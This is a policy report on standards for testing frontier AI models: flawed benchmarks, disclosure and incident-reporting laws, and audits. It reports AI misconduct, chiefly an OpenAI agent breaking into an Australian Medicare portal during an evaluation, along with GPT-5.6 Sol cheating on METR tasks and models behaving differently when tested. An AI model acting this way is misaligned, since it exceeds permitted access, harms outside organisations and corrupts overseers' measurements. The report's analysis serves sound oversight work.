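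The review covers academic work up to 2024. It leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and many of the tests that matter to frontier regulators come from companies and government institutes. Most articles had only one main reviewer. Where two people reviewed the same article, their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The exact percentages therefore deserve less weight than the overall pattern.

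A standard could require evaluators to follow most of Bean and colleagues' eight recommendations, including defining the property being measured, testing for leaked questions, reporting uncertainty and analysing the model's errors. The last recommendation, that designers justify why their tasks and scoring represent the real-world property, is harder to standardise. A standard can require a written justification, but someone who understands cyberattacks has to judge whether it is sound.

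### Broken tasks

Even a well-chosen benchmark may contain defective tasks. In SWE-bench Verified, a model tries to repair 500 faults from open-source software projects, and hidden tests check each repair. OpenAI published the benchmark in 2024 after experts had reviewed 1,699 candidate tasks, with three assigned to each, to remove the defective ones. It became a standard measure of coding ability.

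In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported on an audit of the 138 tasks in the benchmark that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers checked each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the hidden tests required details that the task description never mentioned. One test required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

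The audit looked only at tasks that models tended to fail, so 59.4% isn't the error rate for the whole benchmark. But the roughly 82 faulty tasks it found are about 16% of the full set, above the earlier estimate of 5–10% in *SWE-bench Verified* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. These faults make a model look less capable than it is, which is the more dangerous kind of error in a test of hacking ability.

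OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents under human supervision found 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks broken, and human engineers found 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, which describes one person's separate audit, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%.

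The best reported score on those 731 tasks was 80.3%, which means about 144 failures. Even if all of these were on broken tasks, the model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the agents' count and 105 by the engineers'. Some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that incomplete repairs could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records. A standard that named SWE-Bench Pro in the spring of 2026, on the advice of a leading developer, would have been out of date within months.

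FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, had similar trouble. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By June the share had risen to 42%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the new edition corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12.

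These benchmarks had careful designers and far more public scrutiny than a confidential test of dangerous abilities gets, so the confidential tests probably have at least as many errors. But OpenAI notes that models have made such errors easier to find, so a standard could reasonably require an audit of every task before a new edition takes effect, and another once models start to do well on that edition.

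### Leaked answers

The SWE-bench audit also found that models had seen some of the answers. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors thought almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required an option that the instructions did not specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the option from the software's release notes.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each task, in up to 15 rounds, to draw out what they had memorised. All three could reproduce either the original human repair or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Google's model needed only a task's identification number. OpenAI concluded that rising scores on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

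This can happen without cheating. The tasks came from public software projects, and developers train their models on public software. Bean and colleagues point out that even if no tasks leak into the training data, developers who keep trying to improve their scores on a popular benchmark will gradually favour techniques that suit it.

Leaked test questions raise a score and overly strict tests lower it, but a regulator can't assume that the two errors cancel out. An inflated score on a hacking test errs towards caution. However, once a benchmark is known to have leaked, a developer can attribute an alarming result to memorisation, and the regulator will have trouble showing otherwise.

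### Tests that models outgrow

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model "saturates" three benchmarks, with 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building software exploits. A perfect score doesn't show whether a model only just managed the hardest task or is capable of much more. If the next model also scores 100%, the test can't show whether it is more dangerous.

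Measurements become less precise well before a model reaches the top of a test's range. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't, to locate the limit between them. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The estimate for the previous leading model was half as long, but the interval was too wide to show whether progress had sped up.

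The obvious remedy is to write harder tasks, and METR did so in November 2026. Its new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents the update, adds in its full title that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Part of the difficulty is that timing a person on a month-long task takes a month.

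Longer tasks also tend to be harder to grade, because people may disagree about whether the result is good. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index of AI capabilities. High benchmark scores can therefore overstate how useful a model is in an ordinary job. This should not reassure regulators much about hacking, because models have improved fastest at tasks where software can check the result, and software can check whether a break-in worked.

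### NIST's blind tests

The natural solution to leaked answers is to hide the questions. NIST does this in its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that tests models on unseen data. Outside researchers supply an original dataset and a task. Developers submit models, and NIST runs and scores them all in the same way. It plans to publish each score with a measure of its uncertainty.

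AITE is still very small. NIST (2026) launched it in July with three tests and results from a single model. As NIST's *AITE Overview* describes them, the tests cover these subjects:

- controlling quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that can hold single electrons (641 trials);
- checking variants in the human genome (10,000 trials);
- recognising public-safety emergencies in images (3,000 trials).

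None of these has much to do with the risks that worry frontier regulators. NIST hopes to have hundreds of tests eventually, but it has set no dates and says the pace will depend on its capacity and on how many people take part. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor result can decline to take part.

Within its scope, the programme prevents developers from training on the test data and makes scores from different laboratories comparable. But hidden questions can still be irrelevant, or become too easy as models improve. Hiding them may also make errors harder to find, since outsiders discovered some of the faults in SWE-Bench Pro by reading its tasks. NIST's *FAQs* caution against drawing broad conclusions from so few tasks and state that publishing a result is not an endorsement. A hidden set of hacking tasks run in the same way would give a regulator much better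 evidence than a public benchmark, but only about performance on those tasks.

### Why a low score proves little

A single genuine success shows that a model can break into a test network. If the model fails, the cause may be weak elicitation, a refusal or a broken task rather than a lack of ability. To conclude that the model lacks the ability, the regulator has to assume three things that the test can't establish: that none of these caused the failure, that the tasks covered every important kind of attack, and that no attacker will try harder than the evaluator did.

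In its first-year account, AISI wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker could. It had also found that performance varied greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area was not enough to judge how much a model might help in others. AISI's methods have improved since then, but the same limit applies to any test that samples only some tasks and some ways of using a model.

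What a model can do also changes after the test, sometimes without any change to the model itself, so a correct result may be wrong a few months later. Somebody may release better agent software, or the developer may connect the model to web search or let customers train it further. The AI Security Institute therefore suggests testing again after such changes. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so good behaviour in a test doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere.

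A regulator can still learn something from failed attempts to get a model to do something. If several teams with different methods and generous budgets all fail, the ability is probably rare or hard to reach. The regulator should take this to mean that nobody has managed it yet with these tools and this much effort, and should treat the finding as out of date when the tools change.

### How a good number can mislead

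If a standard had told METR to count cheating as failure and report the result, METR could have published a single figure for GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40. Transformer notes that this figure would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The report would have been accurate and would have met the standard, but a regulator reading it would have had no reason to suspect that another scoring rule made the figure more than 20 times as large.

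Confidence intervals can add to the false assurance. The interval of 43 to 77% around our evaluator's score doesn't account for the possibility that the tasks are the wrong kind, or that a third of them are broken. No formula quantifies those doubts, so the report shows only the uncertainty that can be calculated.

A certificate contains less information than a test score, because it records only that the standard was met. An auditor who certifies that a developer followed a testing standard confirms that the developer carried out the steps, but a minister or a customer may take it to mean that the model is safe. AISI thought the science was too new for its evaluations to certify safety. In the EU, the mistake could also have legal consequences. If there were ever a harmonised standard on testing frontier models, a developer that followed it would benefit from the presumption of conformity,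 and the authority would have to show that the model fell short in a way the test had missed.

All this can happen even when everyone is honest, and a developer that deliberately chose an easy test would make it worse. A standard could reduce the danger by requiring evaluators to give the result under each plausible scoring rule, state the highest level of ability the test can measure, and list what they did not test next to the score. Our evaluator acknowledged at the end of the report that nobody had tested deceptive emails or compared people with and without the model, but people writing a press release or a ministerial briefing would cut those limitations first.

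### When a flawed common test is still useful

A supporter of common tests could reply that every measure has faults, and that a regulator learns more from one imperfect test of all developers than from ten private tests it can't compare. The correction of FrontierMath supports this view. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), scores on the corrected edition were higher for all models, but the ranking was similar. A regulator that had used the faulty edition to see which developer was ahead would have been about right. But a regulator that had required extra precautions for any model scoring above 50% might have missed models whose corrected scores were above that threshold.

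Running the same tests on different models also exposes unusual behaviour. METR could tell that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than other models only because it had tested the others with the same software.

A regulator can use a faulty common test to compare models if its errors affect all of them about equally. Such a test can show whether a new model is stronger than the last one, or help the regulator decide which developer to inspect first. It is much less reliable when one developer has trained on leaked answers, when one model cheats far more than the rest, or when all of them score close to 100%. It also can't show whether a model is safe enough to release. A private test built around a realistic attack may be better evidence on that question than a common test that isn't, even if no other developer has run the private one.

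Everyone who relies on a common test misses the same things. Private tests are hard to compare, but one of them may include an attack that the common test leaves out. A standard could make the common test a minimum and require developers to report any other tests they ran.

AISI's early practice suggests how a regulator might use such a minimum. AISI ran quick automated tests first, and followed worrying or surprising results with slower work by experts and sometimes studies with human participants. But it did not know how far the quick tests could substitute for the slower ones, so a model that passed might still have had problems that the slower tests would have found. A regulator that copied this approach would also need to run the slower tests on some of the models that passed, to find out how often the quick tests miss something.

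## Standards for disclosure and incident reporting

A regulator can allow for the weaknesses of a test only if the developer reports how it ran the test. A disclosure standard specifies what a developer must report, in what form, by when and to whom, and what it may withhold. These choices affect one another. A developer will write more freely to an agency that keeps the report confidential than to the public, but outside researchers then cannot point out mistakes in the report. A report due on release day can describe the finished product, but it arrives too late to influence the decision to release.

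The main instruments make these choices differently.

| Document | Main contents | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU model documentation form | Design, training data, computing power, energy, permitted uses | Authorities, on request; businesses building on the model get part of it | Ready when the model goes on the market |
| EU safety and security model report | Risk analysis, test results, safeguards, reasons for release | The AI Office | By the time the model goes on the market |
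| SB 53 framework | How the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk | The public | Reviewed yearly; major changes published within 30 days |
| SB 53 transparency report | Basic facts; large developers add risk summaries | The public | Before or at release |
| SB 53 internal-use summary | Risks from models used in-house | California's Office of Emergency Services, confidentially | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
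| SB 53 incident report | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, link to internal use | The same office | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Hiroshima report | Answers about the company's practices | The public, through the OECD | When a company chooses to take part |

### The EU code's form and safety report

The EU's code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, separates ordinary product facts from safety evidence. Its model documentation form asks for the model's name, release dates, architecture, size, licence, intended and prohibited uses, training method and data sources. It also asks, for the authorities only, how much computing power and energy the training used. This information would not help a regulator judge whether the model is useful to hackers.

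That evidence belongs in the safety and security model report, which the code requires only for the most capable models. The developer describes the model and its behaviour, explains why it considers the risks acceptable, and documents its evaluations and safeguards. It also includes randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from the tests, so the AI Office can see some of the raw material as well as the scores. Every report must cover certain risks, including "cyber offence". The public may get a summary if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

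### What SB 53 asks for

California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places heavier duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects that a large developer's published framework must cover. They include how the developer uses national and international standards, sets and assesses danger thresholds, uses outside assessors, secures unreleased models, and manages risks from models it uses internally. The developer has to "describe" its approach to each subject, but can choose how much detail to give.

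Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report with each new model. Most of the required fields are simple, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps they took under the framework. The law's opening findings call for "standardized" reporting, but the law sets no format for these summaries and only encourages developers to match industry best practice.

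The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the reports further. It covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Expert-level assistance from a model is enough for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but in a cyberattack the model has to act "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". That wording seems to exclude attacks in which a criminal uses a model as a skilled assistant and directs it throughout. Our developer could therefore fully comply with SB 53 and report nothing relevant to much of its claim about cyberattacks, whereas the EU code would require an analysis of that risk.

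SB 53 lets a developer propose its own schedule for the summaries of risk from internal use, and doesn't say how much a summary should contain. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and expects enforcement to depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

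Singer, Ziosi and colleagues treat these gaps as decisions California still has to make. In their November 2026 report on implementing the law, they write that the state's early choices will shape its oversight for years, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incoming information about incidents. They also want California to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

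### New York and the Hiroshima framework

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks in laws and bills from California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, differs most from California's law in its treatment of incidents. It allows 72 hours for a report instead of 15 days, and it gives oversight to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. When the governor's office announced the law in December 2025, it said the 72 hours would run from when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, a starting point that could matter more than the shorter deadline.

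In February 2025 the OECD launched the Hiroshima reporting framework, a voluntary scheme that monitors how companies apply the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Companies answer questions in seven areas: risk evaluation, risk management and security, transparency about their systems, governance and incident management, labelling of AI-generated content, safety research, and benefits to society. The OECD publishes the answers, which describe each company's general practices in its own words. A regulator could therefore learn that a developer tests for cyber risk, but not what its latest model scored.

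### STREAM, criterion by criterion

Researchers have written the most detailed proposal for reporting dangerous-capability tests, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025). It sets out 28 criteria for what developers should state about each test in a model report (also called a system card), the document they publish about a new model. Three lead authors drafted separate versions, merged them, and revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies. For each criterion, a report earns half a point for meeting the minimum requirement and a whole point for meeting the fuller requirement.

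STREAM's first version covers benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons, but the STREAM paper says it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity. The table applies STREAM to the evaluator's report on our developer's model, which solved 60 of 100 network break-in tasks with its safeguards off.

| Category | What a report should state | What our evaluator left out |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3 criteria) | The capability and the attacker concerned; which scores would show the capability to be present or absent; a sample task and answer | The type of attacker, those scores and the sample |
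| Test construction and grading (9) | Number of tasks; answer format and scoring; who wrote and checked the grading materials. For human graders: who they were, how they worked, how far they agreed. For an AI grader: which model, how it graded, whether anyone checked it against people or another grader | How the software recognised a break-in, and who checked the tasks. The six criteria on graders don't apply |
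| Elicitation (3) | Exact model version; safeguards in place and any adaptations; techniques used | Whether customers get this version, and what the ten days of elicitation consisted of |
| Performance (3) | Typical or best scores; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions | The number of full runs, and the score with safeguards on |
| Baseline (5) | For a human comparison: who took part, how they scored, how the testers got them to do their best. Otherwise: why there is none, and what comparison replaces it | All of it |
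| Interpretation (5) | The conclusion and its link to the evidence; what would prove it wrong, and whether the evaluator wrote this down beforehand; predictions for the near future; time allowed to interpret results before release; notable disagreements | All of it |

Nineteen criteria apply when software does the grading and there is no human baseline. The evaluator's report does not address ten of them at all, but it gives the score, the uncertainty, the tools and the limits of the test, which is more than many developers publish.

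Leaving out the comparison with human testers would mislead regulators the most. If professional security testers solve 95 of the same tasks, a model that solves 60 is probably about as good as a competent junior tester. If they solve only 20, the model is better at this work than they are.

The evaluator also didn't say in advance what score would be worrying, so our developer could see the 60 and then claim that real danger starts at 70. McCaslin and colleagues therefore want reports to state whether the evaluator chose its score ranges before or after running the test. A third problem is that the tested model may differ from the released one. If the evaluator tested an early snapshot and the developer trained the model for another two months, the released version may well be stronger, and STREAM recommends estimating the difference.

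A regulator should want to know how much time was allowed for interpreting the results, because results that arrived the evening before a launch can hardly have influenced the decision. A prediction about future models is less useful for judging the current one, but it would help an agency decide how soon to test again.

STREAM grades only how developers report their tests, so a developer could get full marks for a clear account of a useless test. McCaslin and colleagues accept this and warn against using the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe. A full account could at least let a regulator see that the test was useless. STREAM also counts only what appears in the model report itself, so a developer can't earn credit for a human baseline in somebody else's paper. Otherwise, an official might have to assemble the evidence from several documents.

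### How much developers disclose

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of them scored the report separately, then all three settled disagreements together and invited the companies to object.

For their best-documented tests, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the Claude Opus 4 report 11 of 23, and the Gemini 2.5 Pro report 5 of 19. The best practices from all the reports combined at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria. No report met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, describing elicitation fully, and stating what evidence would overturn the conclusion.

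Two examples from Reed and colleagues show how an omission changes the meaning of a score. Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it was somewhat better than they were. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model beat them on three of the six tests and was plausibly level on the rest, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test, which makes the model look better by comparison. In the other example, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's designers recommend a harder format, in which the model must find every correct answer. In that format o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, a real improvement that readers could not see in OpenAI's report. The designers published their recommendation only after that report appeared.

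All three assessors had helped write STREAM. The reports they assessed came out in spring 2025, before STREAM existed, and can't show what companies publish now. The assessors also picked companies that already disclosed a lot, so the typical developer probably did worse.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project of researchers at Stanford and other universities, covers more companies in less depth. It scores each company on 100 indicators, covering topics from training data to the model's effects after release. The average score was about 40 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 in 2024. The fall is partly because the researchers changed the group of companies and made the indicators harder to satisfy. Scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM. This range is more informative than the average because IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose most of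 these facts and stay in business. However, IBM sells mainly to other businesses and has less to lose from openness than a company at the frontier.

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, after both studies, so neither measures compliance with it. A compliance study would also be hard to do well, because an outsider can check whether a transparency report contains a risk summary, but the law has no rule for deciding whether the summary is adequate.

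### The Medicare portal breach

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which laid the groundwork for SB 53, argued that even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent every harm, so governments also need reports of what goes wrong. Australia's experience in 2026 shows that the effect of a duty to report incidents depends heavily on its details.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs an incident from almost 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament. As part of an internal evaluation, OpenAI had asked an agent without the usual safeguards of public models to research public medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The break-in happened on 18 June US time, which was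 early on 19 June in Australia. The agent read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server.

The portal held aggregate statistics. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The government's systems had not detected the intrusion, so the information could only have come from the company.

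OpenAI found the breach on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. On 1 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister and did not mention the breach, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026). OpenAI gave notice on 10 September, 30 days after the discovery. It explained that it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

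The notice was an email about a "security vulnerability", sent at 2.42 am to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, saw it almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

### What counts as an incident, and when the clock starts

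SB 53 would probably not have required a report about the Medicare agent. The law's "critical safety incidents" include harm on the catastrophic scale described above, and theft or loss of control of a model if somebody is hurt. Only one category requires no injury or damage: a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The Medicare agent got past somebody else's controls, and nobody has reported that it deceived OpenAI. Even a qualifying report would have gone to California's state government. According to the codified text at Counsel Stack, officials may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the law does not mention foreign governments.

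A definition based on unauthorised access would have fitted better. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports a similar proposal from OpenAI, which wants SB 53 to require monitoring, during training and evaluation, for conduct that could bypass an outside party's security and compromise its confidential information. The Medicare breach would arguably qualify, because the agent got around blocks and read non-public files. But the two conditions are joined by "and", so an agent that broke in and found nothing confidential might not count. A simpler rule would cover any case in which a model enters or changes an outside system without permission, whatever it finds there. Whether a break-in causes harm is often a matter of luck, and the regulator needs to know that the model could get in either way.

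A broad definition of "incident" brings in more reports. When California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, he called the attack one of "80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. An agency could easily read 80 short reports, but it might struggle if companies also had to report every blocked attempt. A standard could therefore ask for individual reports of successful intrusions and periodic totals of blocked attempts.

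A notice's due date depends as much on when the reporting period starts as on how long it lasts. These are the latest dates on which notice could have been given under different rules if the Medicare breach had counted as an incident under each.

| Rule | Latest date for notice |
|---|---|
| 15 days after the incident | 3 July |
| 72 hours after discovery | 14 August |
| 5 days after discovery | 16 August |
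| 15 days after discovery | 26 August |
| 15 days after the developer has confirmed the facts | Unknown; 10 September might have met it |

The five-day rule resembles the one in the EU code, which requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware that their model was involved. The deadline for other kinds of incident is between two and 15 days, depending on the harm.

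Any of the rules that set a deadline from discovery would have got the news to the Australian government before Altman's meeting on 1 September. A deadline that runs from confirmation would have achieved little, because it gives companies more time the more slowly they investigate. A standard should set the deadline from when the developer has reasonable grounds to suspect an incident, and should accept a short first report that may turn out to be wrong. SB 53 already lets developers amend their reports.

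The longest part of the delay was the 54 days before OpenAI discovered the incident, which a reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened. Starting the deadline at the incident would not have helped either, because OpenAI could not have reported on 3 July something it didn't yet know. Shortening that period requires a duty to look for incidents within a set time, such as a requirement to scan the logs of every run with internet access within a week. OpenAI's proposal for monitoring is a step towards such a duty, though the part that Engadget quotes sets no time limit.

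SB 53 requires its incident form to include the date of the incident but not the date of discovery. The 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery, so the Office of Emergency Services would have to add that date to the form to check whether a developer reported on time. A useful form would also include the model version, the safeguards in place, how the developer found out, and which affected organisations it has told, since three other Australian sites may have been involved in this case. The report should go to a named duty officer at the regulator as well as to the affected organisation, because the message in this case was sent to a public mailbox and went unread for more than a day.

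According to Boston 25 News, Australia's planned duty of rapid notification would cover "misaligned behavior" that conflicts with a developer's intentions, which would include the case of the Medicare agent. Piper Alderman notes that the government has not yet defined an incident or specified how quickly notification must happen.

### Secrecy, security and box-ticking

Companies object that disclosure gives away trade secrets. SB 53 lets them redact what they publish, provided that they describe the nature of each redaction, justify it where they can, and keep the full text for five years. This is generous, because the company makes the initial decision about what to redact, and the retention duty does not require it to send the full text to anyone. The trade secret objection is fairly weak for test results. McCaslin and colleagues consulted AI companies to avoid asking for proprietary methods,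 and found that a few sentences would satisfy many of their criteria. The number of tasks in a hacking test, for example, has little value as a trade secret. The objection is stronger for elicitation, where a description of the best techniques might help a competitor.

Security is a better reason for withholding details. If OpenAI had published its method on 10 September, anyone could have tried it on a government server whose operators had not yet read the warning sent to them. Publishing a sample task from a weapons-related model test carries a similar danger. STREAM lets a developer omit sensitive details if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that body's statement about them. Our developer could then keep its hacking tasks out of the public report, and a regulator would still know that someone competent had seen them.

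Critics of box-ticking say companies will fill in every field and reveal nothing. STREAM replaces vague prompts with specific ones to prevent this. For example, it calls for developers to state whether somebody independent reviewed a test's answer key, rather than describe how they made the test. A paragraph about the company's commitment to quality would not answer that question. Frameworks under SB 53 are more prone to the problem because a company can "describe" its approach to all ten subjects in general terms. However, specific fields go out of date faster, and a developer may stop reporting anything that no field covers. Adding a final open question about what else the regulator should know would make that omission harder to excuse.

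Confidential reporting addresses much of the concern about secrets and security, and it probably makes companies more candid. California exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public-records law. The public will get an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. Because there are so few large developers, officials may have to remove a lot of detail to keep a report anonymous, including detail that could help other companies avoid the same mistake. Confidentiality also denies outside experts the chance to correct the developer or the agency. Governments also keep some of their own information confidential. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that Australia published the 18 recommendations of its review but withheld the full text, and that the prime minister suggested this was for national security reasons.

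Companies may still fear punishment even when their reports are confidential. The Australian review recommends exploring protections for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. It also suggests a criminal offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct. The government has accepted both recommendations, so a company's lawyers may see an incident report as evidence for a prosecution unless the new law clearly sets out how officials may use it.

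A standard could divide each incident report into a technical account, sent immediately to the regulator and the affected organisation, and a public summary, released as soon as that organisation had fixed the flaw. The summary would give the developer's name, the kind of system affected, and the dates of the incident, the discovery and the notice. In the Medicare case, those dates would have exposed the delay without helping anyone repeat the attack.

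## How reported information is checked: access, audits and accreditation

Australian officials had to rely on OpenAI's account of what its agent did in the Medicare portal. A reporting standard could have required OpenAI to give the dates and list the files, but someone outside the company would still have had to examine the evidence to establish whether the account was true.

### From the developer to the regulator

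Several organisations usually share this work. The developer makes a claim, and an assessor, such as a testing laboratory or an auditing firm, examines it. An accreditation body checks that the assessor is competent and independent enough. The regulator can then use the result without repeating the work, but it is trusting the developer, the assessor and the accreditation body. If the developer sends the laboratory a weaker model than the one it sells, the laboratory will produce an accurate result for the wrong model, and the accreditation body will have no reason to object.

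Accreditation is the least developed of these checks for frontier AI. A testing laboratory can seek it under the general standard, ISO/IEC 17025, but accreditation normally covers particular methods, and there is no settled method for testing whether a model can hack. An accreditation body could confirm that a laboratory keeps good records, but it would have trouble judging whether ten days of elicitation were enough.

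Standards bodies call this kind of checking *conformity assessment*. The table applies its main forms to our developer's claim about cyberattacks.

| Form of checking | Who does what | What a regulator could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The developer states that the claim is true or that it followed a standard | The developer stands behind the claim and may be liable if it is false |
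| Outside testing | A laboratory tests the model it receives | How that version did on those tasks, under those conditions |
| Certification of a management system | A certification body checks that the company has suitable procedures and follows them | The company has a process for assessing cyber risk, and somebody is responsible for it |
| Full audit | Independent experts examine models, records and decisions, and interview staff | Whether the evidence supports the claim, as far as the auditors could see |

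Even a self-declaration has some value where the law punishes false statements, as the EU's AI Act does when a provider gives the Commission misleading information. An outside test is better evidence about the model, but it doesn't show whether the developer considered the result.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for the system an organisation uses to manage its AI work. The organisation decides which activities the system covers and assesses their risks and their effects on people. It compares its controls with a list in an annex and gives reasons for leaving out any listed control. It must also audit itself and have senior managers review the results.

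A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body, which reads the company's documents and then uses interviews and samples of records to check whether staff follow them. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter visit each year. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets AI-specific requirements for certification bodies, including what their auditors must know about the technology. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems, which bars a certification body from consulting on the systems it certifies. An accreditation body can check the certification body against both standards.

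To certify the developer in our example, the certification body would ask for the procedure on cyber risk, look at some records and talk to the manager in charge. It would not run the 100 break-in tasks or decide whether 60 successes are too many, because certification doesn't require anyone to test a model for hacking ability. Certification of the management process therefore doesn't show that a model is safe.

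Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but this didn't prevent the misconfigured tests in which its models breached three real organisations. The certification body may not have made a mistake, because a sound procedure for setting up tests doesn't rule out a misunderstanding. A regulator can take the certificate as a sign that somebody at the company keeps records. The detailed audit report goes to the company, and the regulator won't normally see it.

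### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal with 48 contributors, calls for a much deeper check. Auditors would have access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims, and would compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm even if it is never put on sale.

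The proposal's "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) indicate how much an outsider can rely on an audit. The last column uses invented reports to show what each level would add to the evidence about our developer's claim.

| Level | Evidence and rough cost | What the auditors take on trust | What they might report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Tests and company documents, over weeks or a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Most of what the company tells them | "The version we received solved 60 of 100 tasks. The company says customers get the same version." |
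| AAL-2 | Mainly direct evidence, gathered over months; $1 million or more | That the areas they sampled are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving them | "We reproduced the score, confirmed that customers get this version, and found no omitted runs in the records we sampled." |
| AAL-3 | Continuous access to all company activities over several years; several million dollars a year | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | "The company has no undisclosed major training run that could have produced a better hacker." |
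| AAL-4 | Hardware and cryptographic checks, probably with government involvement; several million dollars a year | That nobody has a method of evasion unknown to the designers | "The same holds even if the company has tried hard to deceive us." |

The proposal calls its cost figures loose and very uncertain. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult today and AAL-4 as infeasible.

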